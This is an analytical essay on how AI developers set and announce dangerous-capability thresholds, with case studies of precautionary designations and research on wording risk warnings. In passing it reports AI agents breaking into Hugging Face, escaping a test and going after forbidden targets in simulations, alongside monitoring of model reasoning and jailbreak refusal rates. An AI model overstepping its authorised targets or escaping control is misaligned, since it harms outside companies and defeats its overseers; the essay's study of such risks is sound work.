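The complaint that the definition is vague is fair. Model M completes 15% of its attempts on one simulated network. Whether it rates as High depends on whether the network is "reasonably" defended and whether that success rate counts as automation, and the definition doesn't include a required rate.

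Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more numerical. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and continuing the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

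Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework pairs them with early-warning tests that have a lower "alert threshold", meant to flag a model that could reach the critical level before the next round of tests. An alert is therefore a forecast, and it has a separate name from the critical level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that a revision might reach the critical level within months.

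OpenAI also sets scores in advance for its automated tests and calls these scores indicative thresholds. A model that reaches one may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then decides whether it has, based on all the evidence, or asks experts to investigate further.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

The gap between the alert score and the threshold is a safety margin. It has to cover everything that could improve the model's performance before the next test, including better harnesses. The margin has to be surprisingly wide for long tasks.

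Suppose Model M's developer sets the threshold at 10% success on the 50-step break-in. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, a model reaches that threshold when it succeeds at each step 95.5% of the time. If the testers expect new harnesses to add one percentage point per step before the next test, a model now at 94.5% per step could reach the threshold by then. That model would complete the whole task 5.9% of the time today, so the alert score has to be about 6%. If the testers expect a gain of two points per step, the alert score has to be about 3.5%.

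Model M as shipped failed 60 times in a row, which puts its success rate below 4.9%. That is enough to rule out a rate at the 6% alert score but not at the 3.5% one, which would take about 86 failures in a row.

### How the frameworks count later improvements

OpenAI treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because harnesses and other techniques keep improving. It tests with the best harnesses available and with a version of the model that almost never refuses.

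| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the line | High and Critical | Capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
| Earlier sign | Preset scores on automated tests | For AI research, an expected doubling of progress | Alert thresholds |
| What prompts a new assessment | Access to fine-tuning, release of the weights, major new features, or an unexpected jump in ability | Periodic risk reports, each with a cut-off date | Meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance |

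The developer makes most of the changes in the last row, but Model M's missing harness would come from somebody else. OpenAI has committed to monitor new techniques and reassess "as needed", which leaves the timing to OpenAI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has also committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The earlier estimate for Model M gives a 22% chance that a suitable harness arrives within any six months, so a six-monthly check could easily come too late.

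### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques. The policy also linked each threshold to a required standard of safeguards.

The third version, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi repeats a critic's charge that this version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Zinner's account of the policy partly supports this charge. Anthropic lists its own plans separately from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Outsiders can therefore be less certain than before about what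 Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold.

The thresholds also changed. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Comparisons of designations across the year have to account for this, because the same model could meet one version of a threshold but not the other.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for the risks it considers most serious. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company promised a broader revision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it committed to a framework covering safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that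 the rewrite was under way as models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. By 18 November, OpenAI had described some of the new practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

### An outside grading of the frameworks

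*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

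Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They also want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, but all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on this criterion. In the broader category of analysing and evaluating risk, the median score was 17%. A combination of the companies' best practices would score 39%, the lowest such maximum of the four categories.

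A company needs to set a risk tolerance because it can "rule out" a capability only relative to some acceptable chance of being wrong. Two companies that haven't set one could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results without breaking their own rules.

The grades measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing, which may differ from what it does, and the scoring involves judgement. They are based on the 2025 texts, so they can't show whether the 2026 changes helped. The researchers had already found that some companies weakened commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification.

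### What "cannot rule out" claims

Under a precautionary designation, the developer applies the stronger safeguards unless it can show that the model is not dangerous. This "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas it normally falls on whoever says that the model is dangerous.

If the threshold is 10% success, Model M's testers can rule out the capability in the model as shipped. When the model has more compute and better tools, the interval for its success rate is 8% to 26%, which includes the threshold, so the testers cannot rule out or confirm the capability.

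A developer could truthfully use the same phrase after a much weaker test. If a model fails five out of five attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, so the developer couldn't rule out the capability even if the model had no ability at all. Because the statement depends on the testing as much as on the model, outsiders can't tell what it implies about the model unless they know how hard the developer looked.

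The phrase also gives no probability. A developer could use it whether it thinks the chance is 2% or 80%. The cost-loss rule allows a rough inference, since a developer that accepts expensive safeguards presumably thinks the chance is high enough to justify them. But the developer may have other reasons, such as reassuring regulators.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it required stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial was small, and a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

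Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights and added classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the lower standard, so the designation did distinguish between two current models.

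Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. It doesn't appear to have published a conclusion since, and the classifiers became a lasting part of its defences. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic was still running public contests to break its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

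Keeping them may well have been right, because later models were more capable. But the question about Opus 4 was never answered, so nobody can tell from this case whether Anthropic's first precautionary designation was accurate.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and called the step precautionary.

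The designation activated safeguards that OpenAI had already begun to build. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes them as layers: training the model to refuse, classifiers that block harmful use, and later review of accounts to find and stop attackers. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards with each launch after February.

Later evidence supports the direction of the judgement. By August, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, and its agents had broken into a real company during a test the month before. The break-in came five months after the designation, a useful lead time. These events don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had crossed the threshold, because the later models were more capable and worked in a different set-up. A forecast that "a model will cross this threshold within six months" would have been easy to score against them.

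### Astra, August and September 2026

The Astra case went from suspicion to a finding in 25 days. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI also moved Astra's riskier work into isolated environments with limited network access, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Software began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. In the same period, OpenAI described a two-week pause in training, but that pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the Astra warning.

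On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The evidence came from several tests:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, which had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with far less text, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
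- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.
- It also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and used them to turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is less clear how well it fits OpenAI's definition, which requires meeting either of two conditions. One is success against "many" well-defended systems, while the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. The other is carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal, and OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether Astra had done this. OpenAI made the final judgement itself, and outsiders can't repeat it from the published results.

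OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. These results concern whether the ability would reach an attacker or escape control. They don't show that the ability itself is weaker, so OpenAI could consistently raise the level and approve the release on the same day.

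Since 2025, the Preparedness Framework has committed OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and no updated framework appears to have come out before the designation four days later.

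OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then and had held the run back until the new requirements were in place. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that are only forecast to reach Critical, which fits what the company did from 7 August. But OpenAI had not published a Critical standard in advance, so outsiders could not check these safeguards against one or apply it to the next model. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

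### Anthropic's threshold for AI research, November 2026

In its latest designation, Anthropic judged that it had met its AI research threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This standard differs from both "cannot rule out" and proof. Zinner compared three versions of the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

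A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The statement about research is more important, but anyone who had read only the model's documentation would have missed it.

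A good reason to allow a designation based on expectation is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it, so a developer that waits for benchmark results will act late.

The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most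 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

A later estimate also had a wide range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra interpreted the results as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and the public would have learned more from the estimate and its range than from "below a factor of 2".

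Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for hiding methods but a weaker one for leaving out a date, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

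Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step to meet a higher standard. Mathur doesn't connect this step to the threshold, so the delay isn't clear evidence of the designation's effect.

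### Acting before proof

The Astra case is the best argument for acting when a capability cannot be ruled out. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have spent another 25 days in training and testing under weaker controls, only weeks after other OpenAI agents had escaped from a test. The precautions were also mostly reversible, since OpenAI could restart paused work once it met the new requirements. It couldn't have undone the theft of the model or an attack on an outside company.

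The standard also gives developers a reason to test well. A developer that wants to avoid burdensome safeguards has to produce evidence that the model is safe, and a lack of evidence no longer helps it.

Precautionary safeguards give a developer a reason to test for the capability only if the safeguards cost more than the tests. Good studies of biological risk need laboratories, volunteers and months of work. Once a developer has built classifiers for one model, applying them to the next may be cheaper than finding out whether it needs them. The precaution then becomes permanent because nobody has a reason to end it, as seems to have happened after Claude Opus 4.

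A permanent precaution can still protect people, but it stops working as a warning. Suppose a developer releases ten models and two of them have the dangerous ability. If it designates all ten, a designated model has a 20% chance of having the ability, which defenders could have assumed without the designation. If better tests let the developer designate both dangerous models and only one of the other eight, that chance rises to 67%. In this example, both policies catch both dangerous models, but only the second helps defenders decide where to direct their effort.

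The phrase can also be convenient for a developer, which can appear cautious without making a claim that anyone could prove wrong. A hint of dangerous power may even attract customers and investors. The Astra announcement is a poor example of this, because OpenAI followed it with burdensome restrictions and a definite finding. A designation deserves more suspicion if the developer changes nothing in response and never finds out whether the model has the capability.

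On balance, the standard is a sound rule for when a developer should start taking precautions, but a poor way to tell others how likely the danger is. The two uses can be separated, just as US volcano observatories have a code specifically for pilots.

### Adding a test and a date

A precautionary designation should name the test that would settle whether the model has the capability, the results that would count for or against it, and the date by which the developer will report. It should also give a probability or range if anyone can defend one, and separate the description, the forecast and the instruction.

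Anthropic already publishes some of its safety goals in nearly this form. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its public contests combined. It named that comparison as the test of success, set a target date of 1 January 2027 and stated moderate confidence. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. A developer could use the same format for finding out what a model can do, although that is harder to schedule than building a tool.

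For Model M, with its invented figures, a designation could read as follows:

- **Status:** Not ruled out. With 50 million tokens per attempt and better tools, Model M completed 15% of attempts on one simulated network. The threshold is 10%.
- **Forecast:** There is about a 9% chance that the capability will work against real networks within six months, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%.
- **Instruction:** The developer restricts security work to vetted customers from today.
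- **Settling test:** An outside evaluator runs 200 attempts on each of three networks that the testers haven't used, at a computing cost of about $6,000.
- **Decision rule:** Model M has crossed the threshold if it succeeds at least 29 times on any of the three. The developer can rule the capability out under these conditions if it succeeds no more than 11 times on each.
- **Date:** The developer reports the result within eight weeks, and repeats the test if anyone publishes a much better harness.

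The numbers 29 and 11 come from the same 95% intervals as before. With 29 successes in 200 attempts, the lower end of the interval is just above 10%, and with 11, the upper end is just below it. A result from 12 to 28 leaves the question open, and the developer would have to say so and set a new date. Testing three networks also makes it more likely that one will cross the threshold by chance, so a result of 29 on only one of them would justify repeating the test before anyone announced a definite finding.

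If the date passes without a test, the safeguards should stay in place, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by not testing. The developer should have to publish the reason for the delay and a new date. An outside evaluator could hold the decision rule from the start, so the developer couldn't change the rule after seeing the results.

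## Wording the warning

The sample designation for Model M gives a probability, an instruction and a date, and a network defender could misread any of them. Researchers have tested how people read such statements, mostly using climate reports, intelligence reports, and forecasts of eruptions and earthquakes.

### Words or figures

In 2008, New Zealand rehearsed its response to an imaginary volcanic eruption in Auckland. In one bulletin, scientists called an eruption "likely" within two or three days, and in another they gave a 25% to 50% probability within 24 hours. Discussions afterwards showed that one person might see a 50% chance as low and another as high enough for immediate action.

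*The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) describes this exercise and a survey of 179 people. About half were scientists, and most of the rest worked in emergency management, government or related fields. Respondents gave the probability that each of seven phrases conveyed to them. The table compares their best estimates with the scale the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used in 2001.

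| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Best estimates within that range |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | Below 1% | 7% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 64% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 71% |
| Medium likelihood | 33–66% | 87% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 64% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 31% |
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 5% |

Scientists' estimates fell within the IPCC range 45% of the time and other people's 39%. Estimates missed the range most often for phrases at the ends of the probability scale, partly because those ranges are so narrow that a small slip on the survey's slider would put an answer outside them. A writer who relied on words would need these phrases, because the worst harms often have small probabilities.

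Budescu and colleagues found a similar problem among lay readers in 24 countries. They showed people eight sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had intended (*Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*). Readers overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones (*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*).

Defining probability words elsewhere in the document helps little. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. One group saw only the words, another could click a link to a table of official meanings, a third could hover over a phrase to see its meaning, and the last saw the figures in brackets after each phrase.

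The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5% to 20%. If a reader takes it to mean 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the hover text and 66% with the brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had the table or the hover text used it even once. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also cites evidence that a conversion table reduces the mismatch only slightly.

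Official scales also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66% to 100% for the IPCC and 60% to 90% for NATO, while the US intelligence scale puts it at 55% to 80%. Model M's 9% counts as "very unlikely" on the 2001 climate scale and the US intelligence scale. A defender who read only that phrase might reasonably do nothing, although at 9% the $50,000 repairs are worth making.

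The choice between words and figures can affect decisions as well as estimates. In *Uncertainty and decision making*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked scientists and non-scientists whether to evacuate a hypothetical town after an eruption forecast. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast gave the probability in words than when it gave the equivalent figure. The difference was larger among scientists, perhaps because they are used to figures and think of them as more certain. The experiment doesn't establish which decision was right, since evacuating for an eruption that never comes is also costly.

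Negative phrases cause particular problems. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's best estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely", with standard deviations of about 21 points compared with 13. Negative phrases also draw attention to the event not happening. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability. A developer can therefore play down a hazard, without stating anything false, by writing "unlikely" instead of "some chance". Including a numerical probability beside the phrase makes this harder to do.

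Readers can misinterpret numerical probabilities too. People who hear of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow may think that it will rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. A bare "9%" for Model M could likewise mean 9% of networks or 9% of attempts, and the second reading would contradict the 15% success rate from the tests. People also think a "slight chance" of cancer is likelier than a "slight chance" of a sprained ankle because cancer is more severe, and Doyle and colleagues note that severity distorts how people interpret figures as well.

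Some practitioners prefer words to numbers. At the volcano observatory on Montserrat, in the Caribbean, people felt that probabilities complicated communication because they were poorly explained. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit at first resisted putting numbers beside their phrases, because readers might think they had calculated them scientifically, but they got used to it during an eight-year trial. The best-supported choice is a short phrase with the figure next to it and a plain statement of what the figure counts.

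### When in the window

Many people expect an event towards the end of the period stated in a forecast. In the 2011 survey, Doyle and colleagues told participants that volcanologists gave a 68% to 88% chance of an explosive eruption over ten years, then asked how likely an eruption was in particular years. Among those who read "in the next 10 years", 23 rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, 6 rated it as less likely, and 45 rated the two the same. Among those who read "within the next 10 years", the corresponding counts were 16, 8 and 48. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

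If an eruption is equally likely to start at any time, the first one is more likely to come in year 1 than in year 10, because it can come in year 10 only after nine years without one. If the chance of an eruption over the decade is 78%, the middle of the stated range, the probability that the first one comes in year 1 is about 14%, compared with about 4% for year 10.

People who read the "within" wording still seem to have made another mistake, giving a single year something close to the probability for all ten. Of these readers, 65% rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher, though at a constant rate the forecast implies a chance of only about 11% to 19% for a single year. In the evacuation experiment, too, many participants misunderstood how the probability related to the time window, and more of them evacuated in the less likely of two scenarios. The mistake is easy to make because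 a 10% chance within a day sounds smaller than a 30% chance within a week, but at a constant rate it amounts to 52% over the week.

The problem remains when the window is short. Doyle, McClure and colleagues, in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, found that people still judged an eruption more likely towards the end of a window of less than a week. Changing "in" to "within" made no difference for these windows, and scientists did no better than non-scientists.

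For Model M, the 9% is spread almost evenly over the six months, with about 1.6% in the first month and 1.3% in the sixth. Even if the rate at which suitable harnesses arrive doubled every year, the first and last months would each have about 1.7%. A defender who takes "within six months" to mean "in about six months" may see no hurry. But the repairs take two months, so a company that starts them three months late is protected only in the sixth month. Unless the repairs stay useful afterwards, that protection is worth about $13,000 (1.3% of a $1 million loss), much less than the $50,000 the repairs cost.

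The warning should therefore give the first and last dates of the window, mention that the event could happen in the first month, and tell people when to start. Calendar dates also help someone who first sees the warning in its fourth month. The experiments compared only "in" with "within", so these recommendations are inferences from the errors people made.

### How many times as likely, and how likely

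Doyle and colleagues repeat a caution from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-author Adrian Edwards that relative risks and conditional probabilities confuse readers, but they report no results that test either one. The reasons for using both carefully are mainly arithmetical.

If new evidence raises Model M's six-month probability of a break-in from 1.8% to 9%, a headline could accurately call the break-in "five times as likely". The same headline would be accurate for a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, but the right response would differ: none of the four precautions considered earlier is worthwhile at 0.5%, two are at 9%, and all four are at 50%. Similarly, when Japan issued its first Nankai Trough advisory, the chance of a major earthquake was about four times the usual one but still only 0.4%.

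The absolute figure can also mislead on its own, because someone who sees only "0.5%" may not realise that anything has changed. A writer can avoid both problems by giving the old and new figures together, as in "the chance has risen from about 2% to about 9%".

Conditional probabilities need similar care because readers may forget the condition. Model M has a 9% chance overall of working against real networks, and a 40% chance if a suitable harness appears. A reader who forgets the "if" will remember 40% as the chance of a break-in, and a journalist may put it in a headline. The warning should therefore give the 9% first. The 40% can wait for the update announcing that the harness exists, when it becomes useful.

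### Showing what could be worse than forecast

A warning based on weak evidence has to convey that the true risk may be higher than the estimate. *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* (Schneider, McDowell and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to do this with 884 people in California, Oregon and Washington. Participants saw maps forecasting the number of aftershocks in the week after an imaginary earthquake. One group saw only the forecast. The others also saw the uncertainty, shown on a separate map, as fading colours, or as two maps with the lowest and highest numbers reasonably likely.

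In the most revealing trials, participants compared two places with the same low forecast and chose where they expected more aftershocks. The forecast for one place was much less certain. Aftershock counts are sometimes far above the forecast but can't fall below zero, so that place had more potential for a bad surprise.

| Map | Chose the uncertain place, low forecasts | Read the level of uncertainty correctly |
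|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | Not asked |
| Lowest and highest numbers | 88% | 83% |
| Separate uncertainty map | 27% | 95% |
| Fading colours | 14% | 88% |

People with the separate map were the best at reading the uncertainty but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. Before they began, they had all correctly answered a question about what high uncertainty meant. Schneider and colleagues suggest that they may have taken "uncertain" to mean that the forecast was poor, or light colours to mean few aftershocks.

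The maps with the lowest and highest numbers were clearly the best of the three uncertainty displays. In these trials, though, they did no better than the map that left uncertainty out (a difference of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 7.2). People who saw only the forecast had no uncertainty information, so their 86% probably reflects other features of the map, such as where the two places were. The experiment is stronger evidence that some uncertainty displays mislead people than that showing the lowest and highest numbers improves their judgment.

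For Model M, "about 9%, but possibly as low as 2% or as high as 18%" is therefore safer than "about 9%, with high uncertainty", which could make the danger sound smaller. The range also shows a company that it might need night-time monitoring, which is worthwhile above 15%. Applying findings about maps to sentences is a guess, however, and people may focus on the upper limit. In an earlier experiment that Schneider and colleagues describe, people who saw a worst-case map tended to predict stronger winds. Putting the 9% first may reduce this effect.

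People often confuse the chance of an event with confidence in the estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares an argument that an AI system is safe to a forecast of sunshine. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next one. That confidence is separate from any probability given in the forecast. The paper recommends showing confidence to executives visually where possible, but the visuals should be tested first, given how badly two of the aftershock maps did. Even a good map takes mental effort to read, and *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, which used eye tracking with 81 people near a New Zealand volcano, found that early-stage maps with more uncertainty took more effort.

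### L'Aquila and the danger of reassurance

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes worried residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy. A senior official of the national Civil Protection Department urged calm, telling a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. About a week later, on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

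In 2012, a court convicted the official and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. It found that they had given the public "inexact, incomplete and contradictory information" (quoted by Schneider and colleagues). But in 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced the official's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

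People still dispute how far the experts shared responsibility for what the official told the public, and how many residents stayed indoors because of it. Many scientists saw the trial as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody could have done. The prosecutors replied that the charge was for assessing the risk carelessly. The error in wording is clearer. An official could truthfully have said that a major earthquake was unlikely, but the tremors did not make one less likely. The reassurance gave people a reason to drop precautions that were easy to take.

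A developer could make the same mistake after a failed test by writing "Model M cannot break into company networks" because the model failed in all 60 attempts. A manager who read that might cancel the repairs. An accurate statement would say that the model as shipped failed all 60 attempts, and would mention its later successes. Reassurance belongs in a warning only where evidence supports it, for instance to tell customers that they don't need to stop using Model M for ordinary work.

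### Experiments with messages about AI

The AI experiment closest to a practical warning concerns health advice. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 US adults online and divided them into five groups. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer under a chatbot's answers. The other four read a series of cards that each named a risk of language models, explained it and gave an example. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, and came with or without an explanation of how the models work.

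The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from an average of 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Adding explanations of how models work had no clear effect.

Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI, but confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading the cards, while people who were less fond of analytical thinking reported less. These two results are tentative because the researchers tested 15 such combinations, enough for one to look significant by luck.

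Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too much, and the experiment didn't measure whether their decisions got better. The comparison group didn't use the cards, so some of the drop in trust may come simply from spending time thinking about what could go wrong. The flat confidence score matters most for someone writing a warning, because people can learn that a system is risky without feeling any better able to decide what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they explained how to respond.

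A broader worry is that warnings about future catastrophes distract people from harm that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits. A control group read none.

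Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophes.

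This is good evidence against a large distraction effect in individual readers shortly after they read headlines. We can infer little from it about whether years of such coverage change what governments fund or newspapers report.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. A campaign group could use that result directly, but network defenders need warnings that help them understand a hazard and respond to it, and a message can mobilise people without helping them do either.

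None of these experiments tested a warning about a latent capability that stated a condition, a probability and a time window. They give some support for describing concrete harm and spelling out what to do, and they reduce one worry about mentioning severe outcomes. The evidence on how to phrase a probability or a time window comes from other hazards. AI may differ, because readers know what an eruption is but few can clearly picture a harness that doesn't exist yet.

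### Two drafts for Model M

A developer in a hurry might publish this:

> Model M may develop dangerous capabilities. We urge all users to remain vigilant.

A complete version for network defenders and Model M's customers could read as follows. All the figures and dates are invented.

> Between 1 March and 31 August, criminals with ordinary skills could use Model M to break into company networks if somebody builds better software for running it. In the form we sell, Model M failed all 60 attempts on a simulated network, but with more computing time and better tools, it succeeded in 9 of 60. The chance that this will work against real company networks by 31 August is about 9%, though it could be as low as 2% or as high as 18%. It is about as likely to start working in March as in any later month. We don't know whether the results will carry over to real networks, where staff notice intruders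 and respond, and somebody may already be building the software in private. Network teams should close unused administrator accounts this week. They should also start the repairs on the attached list now, which take about two months, if a break-in would cost more than about 11 times as much as the repairs. Managers should plan for night-time monitoring and for disconnecting remote access, but should not start either yet. We will advise you again if the software appears. Model M customers can carry on with ordinary work, but security work requires vetting from today. On 26 April, we will publish new test results and confirm, change or withdraw this warning.

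The short draft is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "may" covers any probability and there is no deadline. The word "develop" also wrongly suggests that Model M will change by itself, when the likely cause is somebody else's software. A defender who knows this can watch for that software. The complete draft describes the condition without the technical details that would help someone create it.

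"Dangerous capabilities" could mean anything from rude answers to biological weapons, so the complete draft specifies the break-in and who might carry it out. The draft includes both test results because the 60 failures alone would reassure people too much, and the nine successes alone could suggest that anyone can already carry out the break-in with the product on sale.

"Small but real chance" is a positive phrase, and the figure beside it narrows how readers can interpret it. The next words make clear that the 9% is the chance of success against real networks, so that readers don't mistake it for a share of companies or attempts. The limits replace a phrase such as "highly uncertain". The warning omits the 40% because that figure applies only once the software exists.

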